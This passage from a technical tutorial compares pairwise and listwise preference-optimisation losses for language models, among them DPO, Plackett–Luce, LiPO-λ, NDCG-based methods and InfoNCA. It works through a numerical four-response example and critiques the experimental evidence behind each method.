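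This dependence explains the overfitting that Ouyang and colleagues saw when they shuffled the comparisons for InstructGPT's reward model. In a ranked list of nine, each response is compared with eight others, so a single pass over the shuffled comparisons can use it eight times. Grouping the comparisons by prompt solved the problem. In their final set-up, a batch held 64 prompts and up to 2,304 comparisons. Changing the learning rate by as much as 50% made little difference, but extra passes over the data quickly caused overfitting.

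Grouping the comparisons changes only when they take effect. B's pushes of −0.62, +0.27 and +0.18 add up to −0.17 before the parameters move. In a shuffled dataset they would act in three separate updates, possibly far apart, and each update would give the model another chance to memorise B's text. Ouyang and colleagues measured this on a reward model. A DPO policy trained on shuffled pairs would process each response just as often, so it seems likely to have the same problem, but their experiment doesn't test that.

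Dividing each prompt's loss by its number of pairs also matters because, as Lambert points out, prompts with more responses otherwise dominate the loss. A list of nine responses has 36 pairs and a list of four has 6, so the longer list would count six times as much. In the example, the division changes the all-pairs pushes to +0.21, −0.03, −0.04 and −0.14.

Averaging loses some of the information in the ranking. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) proved for a simplified reward model that training on pairs split from a ranking leads to the right answer but uses the data less efficiently than a loss on the full ranking.

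### What each method costs

If the six pairs from a list of four responses are trained on separately, the policy processes two responses per pair, or 12 in total. A grouped update processes each of the four responses once, and each comparison is then a subtraction. For a list of K responses, the policy processes K(K−1) responses with separate pairs and K with grouped pairs, which is 72 against 9 when K = 9.

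DPO also needs each response's probability under the reference model. Because that model never changes, a developer can compute these values once before training and store them, which Lambert says halves peak memory use. If the developer stores one value per response, the example's list takes four passes through the reference model, however many pairs training uses.

Grouping a prompt's responses needs more memory per prompt, because the loss combines the scores of the whole list. With lists of up to six short responses, Yuan and colleagues put only one prompt at a time on each 80-gigabyte GPU and added up the gradients over eight steps to reach a batch of 64 prompts.

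Training on only the best and worst responses takes even less computation, because the model processes only two responses. But it wastes the work already done to generate and judge the other two. In the LiPO experiments, using all the pairs worked better than sampling one pair at a time.

### What pairs discard

Pairs, like rankings, omit the size of the quality gap. In the example, A over D and B over C have the same DPO weight, 0.27, although A's label is far higher than D's and B's is barely higher than C's. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with two lists, one labelled 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 and the other 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. Any loss that uses only the order treats these lists identically, although the second is nearly a three-way tie.

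The simplest remedy is to drop close pairs. *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025) describes a system that gathers candidate replies from a human tutor and three language models, scores them, and does not pair replies whose scores are too close. Applying a threshold of 0.15 to the example's labels would remove the pair in which B is preferred to C. C's push would then change from −0.27 to zero, and B's from −0.17 to −0.44.

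A margin keeps the close pairs but asks for a smaller lead. The loss becomes

−log σ(r(w) − r(l) − m)

where m grows with the difference in quality. In *UltraFeedback* (2023), the paper behind the dataset of that name, the reward model's margin is the difference between the annotated scores, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. For datasets with only rankings, the margin is zero. Using the example's label gaps as margins in DPO would raise the weight of A over D from 0.27 to 0.45, but that of B over C only to 0.29. Meta used a margin in Llama 2's reward model and removed it in Llama 3 because, Lambert reports, the improvements diminished with scale.

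The label also omits the absolute quality of the two responses. *AIR* (2025), a study of how to build preference datasets, trained DPO models on pairs with similar score gaps but different overall scores. Models trained on pairs whose chosen response scored 8 or more did 9.35 points better across benchmarks, and 17.1 points better on ArenaHard, than models trained on pairs whose chosen response scored 6 or less. The study's explanation is that two competent but distinguishable answers give a clearer signal, while comparisons between poor answers add noise. DPO can't take absolute quality into account, but a developer who has kept the ratings can use them to filter the data.

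Cutting a list into pairs also discards each pair's position in the list. A over C involves the first-placed response and C over D involves the last, but both pairs have a weight of 0.38. If the aim is a model that usually gives its best answer, mistakes near the top probably matter more. Using all pairs preserves some of this information, because a response's rank determines how many comparisons it wins. At the start of training, when every weight is ½, the pushes on A, B, C and D are +1.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. These are evenly spaced, so the step from first to second place counts as much as the step from third to fourth.

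Earlier work on summarisation used a hinge loss with a margin that grew with the number of places between two responses in the ranking. Yuan and colleagues left the margin out of RRHF because their results were good without it and tuning it took time.

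## Fitting the probability of a whole ranking

A developer can also treat a whole ranking, such as "A, B, C, D", as one outcome instead of splitting it into six comparisons. The developer then trains the policy to make that ranking more probable. Most methods use the Plackett–Luce model to calculate the ranking's probability from the current scores.

### A ranking as repeated choice

In the Plackett–Luce model, an annotator picks the best of all K responses, sets it aside, picks the best of the rest, and continues until one is left. At each stage, the chance of picking a response is e^r divided by the sum of e^r over the responses still available. The probability of the ranking is the product of these chances.

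The reward r in each exponent equals s + β · log Z(x). The constant multiplies the top and bottom of each fraction by the same factor, so it cancels at every stage, as Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, show in their derivation. Writing s₁ for the score of the top-ranked response, s₂ for the next and so on, the loss is

loss = −Σ log [ e^(sᵢ) / (e^(sᵢ) + … + e^(s_K)) ], summed over i = 1 to K−1

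With two responses, the probability of the ranking is a single fraction, e^(s₁)/(e^(s₁) + e^(s₂)). This equals σ(s₁ − s₂), so the loss is the same as DPO's. For longer lists, the loss is the ListMLE loss from web search, with s as the relevance score.

Rafailov and colleagues derived this listwise form in an appendix to the DPO paper but didn't test it. In their sentiment experiment, they sampled four completions for each prompt and formed all six possible pairs from them.

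### Preference Ranking Optimization

Song, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, arrived at almost the same formula by extending the pairwise loss. They contrasted the best response with all the others, dropped it, contrasted the next one with those below it, and so on down the list. Only afterwards did they remark on the likeness to Plackett–Luce. (Their abbreviation, PRO, is also that of Guo and colleagues' unrelated method.)

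Unlike s, their score is the response's average log-probability per token, with no reference model. To keep the text fluent, they add an ordinary fine-tuning loss on the top response, weighted by 0.05 · (K−1)², which rises from 0.05 for pairs to 0.45 for lists of four.

When a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model was trained on the original Anthropic-HH pairs, its responses received an average score of 55.4 from a separate reward model with this method and 52.8 with DPO. But with two responses the ranking loss is a pairwise loss, so that lead must come from the method's different way of scoring responses or from its fine-tuning term. Adding a third response written by ChatGPT widened the lead to 3.9 points. When the third response came from Alpaca, a weaker model, DPO moved slightly ahead, 59.3 to 58.7. The experiment is therefore poor evidence for the listwise part of the method.

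### The four-response example

With the current scores, e^s is 1.65 for A, 2.72 for B, 1.00 for C and 0.61 for D. These values give the probability of the correct ranking in the following steps.

| Choice | Responses available | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | A, B, C, D | 1.65 / 5.97 = 0.28 |
| B | B, C, D | 2.72 / 4.32 = 0.63 |
| C | C, D | 1.00 / 1.61 = 0.62 |

The product is 0.11, which gives a loss of 2.23. If the scores were equal, each of the 24 possible rankings would have a probability of 0.04. The most probable ranking is currently the model's own order, B, A, C, D, with a probability of 0.14.

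At each stage, the chosen response gets a push of one minus its probability, and every other available response gets minus its own probability.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing A from four | +0.72 | −0.46 | −0.17 | −0.10 |
| Choosing B from three | | +0.37 | −0.23 | −0.14 |
| Choosing C from two | | | +0.38 | −0.38 |
| Whole ranking | +0.72 | −0.08 | −0.02 | −0.62 |
| All pairs, for comparison | +1.27 | −0.17 | −0.27 | −0.83 |

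The ranking loss pushes each response in the same direction as the all-pairs loss, but in different proportions. Under all pairs, A's three wins count separately and total 1.27. In the ranking loss they share one softmax, so the push on A can never exceed 1. The comparison of C with D has a weight of 0.38 under both losses, so it matters relatively more in the ranking loss. D receives 86% of the total downward push, compared with 65% under all pairs.

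This emphasis on the bottom of the list is strongest at the start of training, when all scores are zero. The ranking loss then pushes the four responses, from best to worst, by +0.75, +0.42, −0.08 and −1.08. The gap between the pushes on third and fourth place is 1.0, while the gap between first and second is 0.33. With a loss over all pairs, these gaps are equal. For a list of nine, the best response starts with a push of +0.89 and the worst with −1.83.

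The lopsidedness comes from building the ranking from the top down, because the last response loses at every stage while the first wins only once. If the annotator instead repeatedly removed the worst response, the initial pushes would be the mirror image: +1.08, +0.08, −0.42 and −0.75. Both are reasonable descriptions of how someone ranks four answers, but they lead to different losses for K > 2.

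### A constant added to every score

Adding 10 to all four scores multiplies every e^s by e^10, which cancels from each fraction. The ranking's probability stays at 0.11 and none of the pushes change. Rafailov and colleagues proved that such constants don't affect preferences, for Plackett–Luce rankings as well as pairs.

The Plackett–Luce loss depends on how far apart the scores are, but contains no information about where zero lies. Doubling all four scores would raise the ranking's probability from 0.11 to 0.15, but the Bradley–Terry model is sensitive to spacing in the same way, so this is no advantage of lists. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) lists better calibration as an advantage of list-level training, on the grounds that pairwise models learn only differences while "listwise models learn absolute reward scale". This is a mistake for the Plackett–Luce loss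 that the guide goes on to present.

Because its scores have no zero point, a Plackett–Luce reward model can tell a developer whether one answer is better than another to the same prompt, but not whether either is good enough to show a user. When the loss is used to train a policy, the missing zero point also means that the probabilities of all the listed responses can fall together, as they can under DPO. The policy's probabilities over all possible responses must add up to one, but this hardly constrains a list of four responses, which accounts for very little of the total.

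In one variant of Preference Ranking Optimization, Song and colleagues multiply each losing response's score by its reward gap from the winner, and the winner's score by the largest of those gaps, so that a slightly worse response is penalised less than a much worse one. With the example's labels as rewards, the multipliers when A is the winner are 0.8 for A, 0.2 for B, 0.3 for C and 0.8 for D. Because the multipliers are not all equal, a constant added to all the scores no longer cancels, and the loss depends on the overall level of the scores even though that level has no intended meaning.

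### Single-best and top-k feedback

If an annotator names only the best response, the likelihood has only the first stage. The table's row for choosing A from four gives the pushes for the example. *STAIF* (2026), a method for teaching models to follow complex instructions, uses this one-stage likelihood with the DPO score to compare one good response with several unranked bad ones.

The drawback of stopping there is that B, the second-best answer, gets by far the largest downward push, −0.46, because it has the highest score among the responses the annotator didn't choose. D, which is much worse, gets only −0.10.

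For top-k lists, the Ranked Choice Preference Optimization (RCPO) of Tang and Feng includes the first k stages in the loss. When the feedback names A and then B, the pushes on A, B, C and D become +0.72, −0.08, −0.40 and −0.24. The push on B is now close to zero, and most of the downward push is on C and D. C is pushed down more than D only because its current score is higher.

RCPO works with any choice model whose probabilities depend only on the rewards, as long as a developer can compute the likelihood and its gradient. One such model is Plackett–Luce, which economists call multinomial logit.

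### A model that uses only the order

The other model that Tang and Feng try, Mallows-RMJ, ignores the distances between scores. It assumes that each prompt has a central ranking and that annotators' rankings scatter around it. RMJ stands for "reverse major index", the measure of how far one ranking is from another. They chose this measure because it gives a simple formula for the chance of picking a response, which is proportional to φ^d. Here d is the number of available responses that the central ranking places above that response. The dispersion φ lies between 0 and 1, and a low value means that annotators mostly agree.

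With φ at 0.5, the four places in a list have probabilities of 0.53, 0.27, 0.13 and 0.07. The policy's scores determine the central ranking, currently B, A, C, D, so A's chance of being picked is 0.27. If B's score rose from 1 to 5, A's chance would stay the same, whereas under Plackett–Luce it would drop from 0.28 to 0.01.

For single-best feedback, the loss is −log φ times the number of responses that score above the chosen one. A count changes in jumps, which gives gradient descent nothing to follow, so Tang and Feng replace it with a smooth sum:

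loss = −log φ · Σ σ(sᵢ − s_w)

where w is the chosen response and the sum runs over the others. Each comparison now has a weight of σ(1 − σ), which is largest when the two scores are equal and shrinks as they separate in either direction. If a rejected response leads the chosen one by 5, DPO gives the pair a weight of 0.99 and this loss gives it 0.007 (with −log φ set to 1). This has the same advantage and drawback as KTO's small updates on such examples.

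The top-k version compares neighbours among the named responses and then compares the last of them with everything left over. The comparison between places i and i+1 has a multiplier of K − i. For the top two of the example's four responses, the loss is

−log φ · [3σ(s_B − s_A) + σ(s_C − s_B) + σ(s_D − s_B)]

With −log φ at 1, the pushes are +0.71, −0.36, −0.20 and −0.15. The corresponding Plackett–Luce loss pushes B down by only 0.08. Mallows-RMJ thus corrects the misordering at the top much more strongly, and this top-2 version did best on most benchmarks in Tang and Feng's tests. It also needs a value of φ for each prompt, which they estimate from a measure of entropy, so prompts on which preferences seem more settled get more weight.

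### Ranked divergences

In *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, Haldar, Xing and Song (October 2026) turn the rankings into two distributions over responses, one weighted towards high ranks and one towards low ranks. They train the policy to tell these distributions apart, without fitting a probability to the whole ranking. A *divergence* measures how much two distributions differ, and each choice of divergence gives a different loss. They call this family of losses f-RPO.

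The two distributions come from a sampling scheme:

1. Pick a rank i from 1 to K−1, with probability proportional to K − i. The response at that rank goes into the preferred distribution.
2. Pick a lower rank j, with probability proportional to j − i. The response there goes into the unpreferred distribution.

In the example, this gives each response the shares below. The last two columns show the pushes for the two divergences that worked best in the experiments.

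| Response | Preferred share | Unpreferred share | Push, reverse KL | Push, total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.00 | +0.30 | +0.06 |
| B | 0.33 | 0.08 | +0.04 | +0.02 |
| C | 0.17 | 0.28 | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| D | 0.00 | 0.64 | −0.64 | −0.08 |

Reverse KL pushes B's score up slightly even though the model already ranks B too high. Under reverse KL, a response's score should end up at the logarithm of the ratio of its preferred share to its unpreferred share. For B that is log 4, or about 1.39, which is above its current score of 1.0. The misordering disappears only because A's score rises faster.

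Although f-RPO starts from rankings, it is a pointwise loss, so changing one response's score doesn't affect the gradient on another's. The list determines only the weights, much as it determines the labels in quantile reward methods. The gradients on the scores don't sum to zero, so the loss also sets the overall level of the scores. With two responses per prompt, f-RPO reduces to an existing family of losses that includes versions of KTO and BCO.

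Haldar and colleagues prove that, at the minimum of the loss, a better response never has a lower score than a worse one, though the two may be equal, provided that the weights favour higher ranks as these do. Under total variation, the ideal score depends only on whether a response's preferred share is the larger of the two, so a fully trained policy would separate good responses from bad ones without ranking the responses within either group. A higher score also doesn't guarantee a higher probability. If the reference model strongly favours D, the policy may produce D more often than A unless β is small enough for the scores to outweigh that preference.

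The total-variation version of f-RPO beat its starting model on 81% of prompts for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and 55% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The Plackett–Luce version of DPO won on 57% and 49%, respectively. After filtering, the data included only rankings in which neighbouring responses had clearly different rewards, so the results don't show how f-RPO performs when rewards are close.

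### Near-duplicate responses

Plackett–Luce has a property called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018) defines this to mean that the ratio between the chances of choosing any two items doesn't depend on which other items are available. In the example, the odds of A against B are 1.65 to 2.72, with or without C and D.

That is implausible when one response nearly duplicates another. Suppose we add B′, a light rewording of B with the same score, to the list. A's chance of being picked as best falls from 28% to 19% under the model, and B and B′ get 31% each. But an annotator who preferred A to B would almost certainly prefer A to B′ too, so A's chance should stay near 28%, and B and B′ should split B's old share. In the textbook version, a traveller chooses between a car and a red bus, and adding a blue bus shouldn't lower the chance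 that they take the car.

The error comes from the assumption used to derive Plackett–Luce, that an annotator judges each response by its reward plus independent random noise for each response. An annotator's fondness for B's approach is part of that noise, but it applies equally to B′, so the noise for the two responses is not independent. Labels from a reward model have the same problem, because the model will give B and B′ almost the same reward, and A will beat both or neither.

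When the annotator picks A from this longer list, the downward pushes on B and B′ add up to 0.63, compared with 0.46 for B alone. The two texts are nearly identical, so both pushes move the policy in much the same direction. An approach that appears twice in the sample therefore gets a larger penalty.

Such lists are common because samples from one policy often resemble each other. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) notes that exact duplicates are easy to merge but unlikely in generated text, so near-duplicates are the realistic problem. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) reports that standard pairwise Bradley–Terry reward learning is also sensitive to near-duplicates, and that one remedy is to give less weight to responses that closely resemble many others.

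It is less clear how badly the assumption fails in practice. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. It found that a single score per model poorly predicted votes between closely related models. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, while the two models' results against other models implied 60.3%. Those scores average over many prompts, and Bakshi and colleagues caution that the finding may not apply to scores for single responses.

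In a more direct test of choice from a list, four language-model judges picked from three answers. Across all prompts together, a near-copy took a disproportionate number of votes from the answer it resembled, but this changed the odds by only about 10%. Within a single prompt, the case that matters for preference optimisation, the effect was smaller and was clear for only two of the four judges.

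*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) reports a much larger effect in a pre-registered test of Jev, a model that outputs probabilities over a given set of options. Adding a paraphrase of a competing option lowered the correct option's average probability from 0.656 to 0.640, whereas under independence of irrelevant alternatives it would have fallen to about 0.49. Jev receives all the options at once and can detect a paraphrase, so the result is most relevant to lists labelled by a similar judge. There is little direct evidence on whether independence holds for human rankings of several responses to one prompt.

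Removing near-duplicates before training is the simplest precaution. RCPO could also replace Plackett–Luce with a nested logit model, which groups similar options and lets the options within each group share noise.

### Ties and the lower ranks

Plackett–Luce gives no probability to ties, but people often declare them. In the Chatbot Arena votes, Bakshi and colleagues found ties in 35% of comparisons between unrelated models and 44% of those between versions of the same model. An annotator who has to produce a strict ranking must break such ties, and the loss then treats the result as a real preference.

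In the example, B and C have labels of 0.7 and 0.6. A slightly different annotator might rank the responses A, C, B, D, which would change the push on B from −0.08 to −0.90 and the push on C from −0.02 to +0.60. Using all pairs wouldn't help, because reversing that one comparison moves B and C by 1.0 each. If the developer knows that the two responses tied, a better option is to maximise the sum of the probabilities of both orders, 0.11 and 0.05. Some extensions of Plackett–Luce also allow ties.

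The loss also weights every stage of the ranking equally. In a ranking of nine responses, the first of the eight stages picks the best response and the other seven order the rest. Those later choices are probably less reliable and less important, yet the gradients at the start of training are largest for the responses at the bottom of the list.

The obvious remedy is to cut the list off after the top k. Tang and Feng varied k with lists of five responses and got better AlpacaEval results from top-2 feedback than from longer rankings. They suggest that the order of the remaining responses is harder to judge. Their labels came from a reward model, so annotator fatigue can't explain the result, but a reward model may also order mediocre answers unreliably. Haldar and colleagues found that ranking more responses kept helping, but they had removed near-ties from their data. The two results are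 compatible if lower ranks are useful only when the labeller can tell the responses apart. Wu and colleagues instead keep the full ranking and allow for mistakes in it by mixing in the loss for the least probable order.

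## Weighting comparisons by rank position and quality gap

Losses that use only the order of the responses treat the labels 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 the same as 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. Developers who have graded labels can instead include the size of the gaps in the loss and give more weight to mistakes near the top of the list. The best-known way of doing both comes from web search.

### Discounted cumulative gain

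Search engineers often judge a page of results by its *discounted cumulative gain* (DCG), which adds up the quality of the items and counts those near the top more heavily:

DCG = Σ Gᵢ / D(τᵢ)

The gain, Gᵢ = 2^(ψᵢ) − 1, grows with the label ψᵢ. The position τᵢ is the response's place in the order given by the model's current scores. The discount, D(τ) = ln(1 + τ), grows down the list, so a response in fourth place contributes 43% of what it would in first.

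In the four-response example, the model's order (B, A, C, D) has a DCG of 2.106 and the correct order has a DCG of 2.235. Dividing the first by the second gives a *normalised* DCG (NDCG) of 0.94.

DCG can't serve as a loss in this form because its gradient with respect to the scores is zero almost everywhere. It depends on the scores only through the positions, so a small change in a score usually leaves it unchanged, and it jumps when two responses swap positions.

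### The LiPO-λ weight

Liu and colleagues get round this with a method from web search called LambdaRank. Their version, LiPO-λ, keeps DPO's logistic loss on every pair in the list but multiplies each term by the amount that DCG would change if the two responses swapped places. Before the swap, responses i and j contribute Gᵢ/D(τᵢ) + Gⱼ/D(τⱼ). Afterwards they contribute Gᵢ/D(τⱼ) + Gⱼ/D(τᵢ). Nothing else on the list moves, so the size of the change is

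Δᵢⱼ = |Gᵢ − Gⱼ| · |1/D(τᵢ) − 1/D(τⱼ)|

and the loss is

Σ Δᵢⱼ · log(1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ))), summed over pairs in which i has the higher label

Two responses with the same label have the same gain, so the loss doesn't force an order on them. If the model already ranks the two lists above correctly, the weight on the best-versus-worst pair is 0.71 in the list whose labels are far apart and 0.01 in the list whose labels are nearly tied.

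For the four-response example, the weights are:

| Comparison | Difference in gain | Difference in 1/D | Weight Δ | DPO weight | Δ × DPO weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.080 |
| A over C | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.025 |
| A over D | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.062 |
| B over C | 0.11 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.021 |
| B over D | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.083 |
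| C over D | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.017 |

The net pushes on A, B, C and D are +0.17, +0.02, −0.03 and −0.16. The loss now pushes B up slightly, whereas it pushed B down (−0.17) when all pairs had equal weight. The largest weight goes to B over D, because B is currently first and D last, and swapping them would put the worst response at the top. Together with B over C, that comparison slightly outweighs the one B loses to A. The misordering of A and B still shrinks, but only because A is pushed up more than B.

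Without the difference in gain, the comparison of B over C would have the second-largest weight even though the two responses are almost equally good. If the weight left out the difference in position, the loss would penalise a mistake between third and fourth place as much as one between first and second with the same gap in quality. The trained models did worse when Liu and colleagues held either factor constant.

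### A listwise loss written as pairs

LiPO-λ is listwise because a pair's weight can change when a third response's score changes. Suppose C's score rises from 0 while A's and B's scores stay fixed. When it passes 0.5, C overtakes A in the ranking. A and B are then two places apart, and the weight on preferring A to B rises from 0.13 to 0.17. When C's score passes 1.0, C takes first place and the weight drops to 0.05, because A and B now hold second and third place.

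Researchers have nonetheless classified the loss both ways. *Ordinal Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and Yin, 2024) listed LambdaRank as a pairwise method, but its final version, *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments* (2025), listed the same formula as listwise.

The positions come from the model's scores, whereas the order in Plackett–Luce comes from the labels. The weights therefore change during training as responses change position. At the start, every score is zero, so the positions depend on how the software breaks ties.

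### Smoothing the metric

LambdaRank never differentiates DCG. The alternative is to train on a smooth approximation of it that has a useful gradient.

Permutative Preference Alignment (PPA), the method of Zhao, Wang and Yin, does this with a soft version of sorting. An ordinary sort assigns each place in the list to one response. A soft sort divides each place among all of them, and the shares of place i are a softmax over the responses j of

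[(K + 1 − 2i) · sⱼ − Σₗ |sⱼ − sₗ|] / T

where T is a temperature. With T at 1, first place in the example goes 57% to B, 35% to A, 8% to C and less than 1% to D. The gain credited to first place is the corresponding average, about 0.70, where a hard sort would credit B's 0.62. Raising A's score increases A's share of first place and hence the average, which gives training something to follow.

Although the shares for each place add up to one, a single response's shares across the places may not. Across the four places, A's shares total 1.11 and B's total 0.89, so A's gain would count for too much. PPA corrects this with Sinkhorn scaling, which rescales the rows and columns of the table of shares in turn until every row and column sums to one. Models trained without this step were clearly worse.

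*Optimizing Preference Alignment with Differentiable NDCG Ranking* (Zhou, Wang and Yu, 2024) uses a sorting network, which sorts a list by repeatedly comparing neighbours. The first layer compares places 1 and 2, and places 3 and 4. The next compares places 2 and 3, and K such alternating layers sort any list of K items. To make sorting smooth, the method replaces each swap with a partial one that mixes the two items according to the gap between their scores. Each row and column of the resulting permutation matrix still sums to one, so the matrix needs no rescaling.

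Their method, Direct Ranking Preference Optimization (DRPO), also drops the reference model. It scores a response by its average log-probability per token, plus a bonus that grows with each step down the labelled ranking, minus a multiple of a running average of past log-probabilities at that rank. Because worse responses get a larger bonus, a better response has to lead on the rest of the score by a margin that increases with the number of places between them. Much of DRPO's advantage seems to come from this score. When Zhou and colleagues added it to another smoothed ranking loss, that loss performed almost as well as DRPO.

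A third approximation, ApproxNDCG, smooths the positions themselves:

τ̂ⱼ = 1 + Σ σ(α(sᵢ − sⱼ)), summed over the other responses i

Each response that is well ahead of j adds almost 1 to j's smoothed position. This smoothing can trap the model in a wrong order. If A and B are competing for the top two places, with C and D far behind, A and B together contribute 1.82 to DCG in the correct order and 1.69 in the wrong one. When their scores are equal, they contribute only 1.63, because both have a smoothed position of 1.5. Training would therefore have to make the metric worse before it could correct the order. Soft sorting doesn't have this problem for a pair like A and B, because a tie gives each place the average of the two gains and the total falls halfway between 1.69 and 1.82.

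A close approximation of NDCG isn't necessarily a good loss, either. Lowering the temperature T makes PPA's soft sort more exact, but Zhao, Wang and Yin found that the trained models tended to get worse as the approximation improved, which suggests that closeness to NDCG isn't what makes the method work. Exact NDCG changes in steps, so a close approximation has almost no gradient on the steps and a very steep one between them. They also suggest that when several responses in a list are good and have nearly equal labels, a sharp ranking loss may lower the probability of some of them. Setting T too high also made the models worse.

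Their theoretical case for NDCG is also weaker than it looks. They point out that NDCG reaches 1 only when the order is correct, while the average DPO loss can fall below log 2, its value for tied scores, even when a pair is misordered. This compares the best possible value of NDCG with a middling value of the DPO loss. In the four-response example, NDCG is 0.94 even though the wrong response ranks first. Their proof that NDCG training corrects more misordered pairs than DPO assumes that NDCG training is more likely to move a pair in the right direction.

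### Rewards as targets

The weights in LiPO-λ determine how hard to push two scores apart, but never how far apart they should end up. Soft targets specify the distance. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, derive them from a guessing game. Suppose that one of K responses came from the optimal policy and the rest from the reference model. Given their rewards, the probability that response i is the odd one out is

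targetᵢ = e^(rᵢ/α) / Σ e^(rⱼ/α)

where α is a temperature. The policy's own estimate is the same softmax with the scores s in place of r/α. Their InfoNCA loss is the cross-entropy between the two, and the push on each response is simply its target minus the policy's estimate. With the example's labels as rewards:

| Response | Policy's estimate | Target, α = 1 | Push | Target, α = 0.1 | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
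| A | 0.28 | 0.33 | +0.06 | 0.84 | +0.57 |
| B | 0.46 | 0.27 | −0.18 | 0.11 | −0.34 |
| C | 0.17 | 0.25 | +0.08 | 0.04 | −0.13 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.15 | +0.05 | 0.00 | −0.10 |

The loss is at its minimum when every gap in score equals the gap in reward divided by α. With α at 1, A's score should be 0.8 above D's. It is already 1.0 above, so the loss pushes D's score back up, which no loss based on order alone would do. With α at 0.1, A's score should be 8 above D's and 2 above B's, and the pushes on the scores resemble those from a choice of the single best response. As α approaches zero, the target probability for A approaches 1 and the two sets of pushes become identical, which for two responses makes the loss the same as DPO.

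The derivation assumes that all the listed responses, except the one to be guessed, are samples from the reference model. Datasets such as UltraFeedback collect answers from many models, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply, but the targets are still a reasonable heuristic.

The softmax loss in the LiPO experiments, taken from ListNet, is closely related to InfoNCA and performed poorly. Liu and colleagues explain that such losses suit sparse labels, such as a click on one search result, while sampled responses are mostly plausible and have labels spread over the whole range. But their version made each target proportional to the label, with no temperature to sharpen the targets. In the example, this gives A a target of 0.39 and B a target of 0.30. The result is therefore little evidence of how InfoNCA would perform with a well-chosen α.

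InfoNCA depends only on differences between scores, so it leaves their overall level free. Chen and colleagues also propose a variant, NCA, that fixes the level:

loss = −Σ [targetᵢ · log σ(sᵢ) + (1/K) · log σ(−sᵢ)]

The first term raises a score and the second lowers it. They balance when sᵢ = log(K · targetᵢ), so a response with an above-average target should end up more probable than it was under the reference model. Like f-RPO, this is a pointwise loss whose labels come from a list, because each term contains only one score.

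### Several criteria at once

A label may itself combine several judgements. UltraFeedback rates each response separately on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and these ratings can disagree about which response is best. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing*, give each criterion its own target distribution over the list and train on a weighted average:

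target = Σ λₖ · targetₖ, with weights λₖ that add up to one

The loss is again the cross-entropy with the softmax of the scores. The method is called λ-DPO, but its λ is unrelated to the one in LiPO-λ. Suppose the target for helpfulness is 0.7 for A and 0.1 for each of B, C and D, and the target for honesty is 0.7 for B and 0.1 for each of the others. Weighting the two targets equally gives 0.4 for A and B and 0.1 for C and D. A single ranking would have to place A or B first, whereas the mixture favours both over C and D. However, the mixture doesn't show why A and B are equal, since two criteria that each gave A and B equal targets could produce the same numbers.

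Sun and colleagues vary the weights at random during training and say that a user can then choose a different balance without retraining, but their loss as written doesn't support this. Cross-entropy is linear in the target, so if the policy's only input is the prompt, training with random weights has the same average gradient as training with the mean weights. Training therefore produces one policy with one balance. For a user to choose the balance, the policy would need the weights as an input, for instance added to the prompt.

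### A search metric for a model that gives one answer

DCG discounts lower positions because people looking at search results concentrate on the top ones. A chatbot's user normally sees one response, and the ranked list exists only during training.

Zhou and colleagues defend the metric by arguing that human preferences also put the best items first. But if the aim is one good answer, the usual discount is rather gentle. Second place counts for 63% as much as first, and exactly reversing the correct order in the example still gives an NDCG of 0.70. A stricter metric would count only the top response. The score s is also an odd basis for the ranking, because the model may rarely produce the response with the highest score.

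Zhou and colleagues tracked two small models during training and found that NDCG correlated with the win rate measured by a reward model, at 0.95 for one model and 0.84 for the other. Plain ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in the right order, correlated almost as strongly, at 0.95 and 0.81. Any two measures that improve over a training run will correlate, so these results don't show that optimising NDCG improves answers, or that its emphasis on the top of the ranking helps.

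Other experiments suggest that the exact shape of the metric matters little. Zhou and colleagues tried four discounts, from 1/√τ to 1/τ², and the win rates differed by less than their margins of error. Zhao, Wang and Yin replaced the gain 2^ψ − 1 with ψ itself and saw little change, as expected for labels between 0 and 1, where the two curves are nearly the same. In web search, by contrast, grades often run from 0 to 4 and the exponential gain from 0 to 15, so an excellent page counts far more than a good one. PPA did somewhat worse when it used only the top four of eight places, so the lower places contained useful information.

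The case for DCG as a training signal is therefore mainly practical. It is a reasonable way to give less weight to near-ties and to the order of bad answers, whether or not it describes how people use chatbots.

### How far to trust the labels

All these methods treat the numerical labels as meaningful, and a reward model supplied those labels in most of the experiments. Zhao, Wang and Yin acknowledge that such labels may differ from human judgements, as do Zhou and colleagues.

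Even if the reward model is accurate, LiPO's labels may not measure the right quantity. Each label is an answer's average chance of beating the others in its list, so the same answer gets a higher label when the others are weak. An answer can also have a high chance of winning when it is only trivially better. If two answers differ only by a spelling mistake, for example, nearly every judge will prefer the correct one, so its chance of winning is close to 1. LiPO-λ treats the gap in labels as a gap in quality, although that gap partly measures how predictable the preference is.

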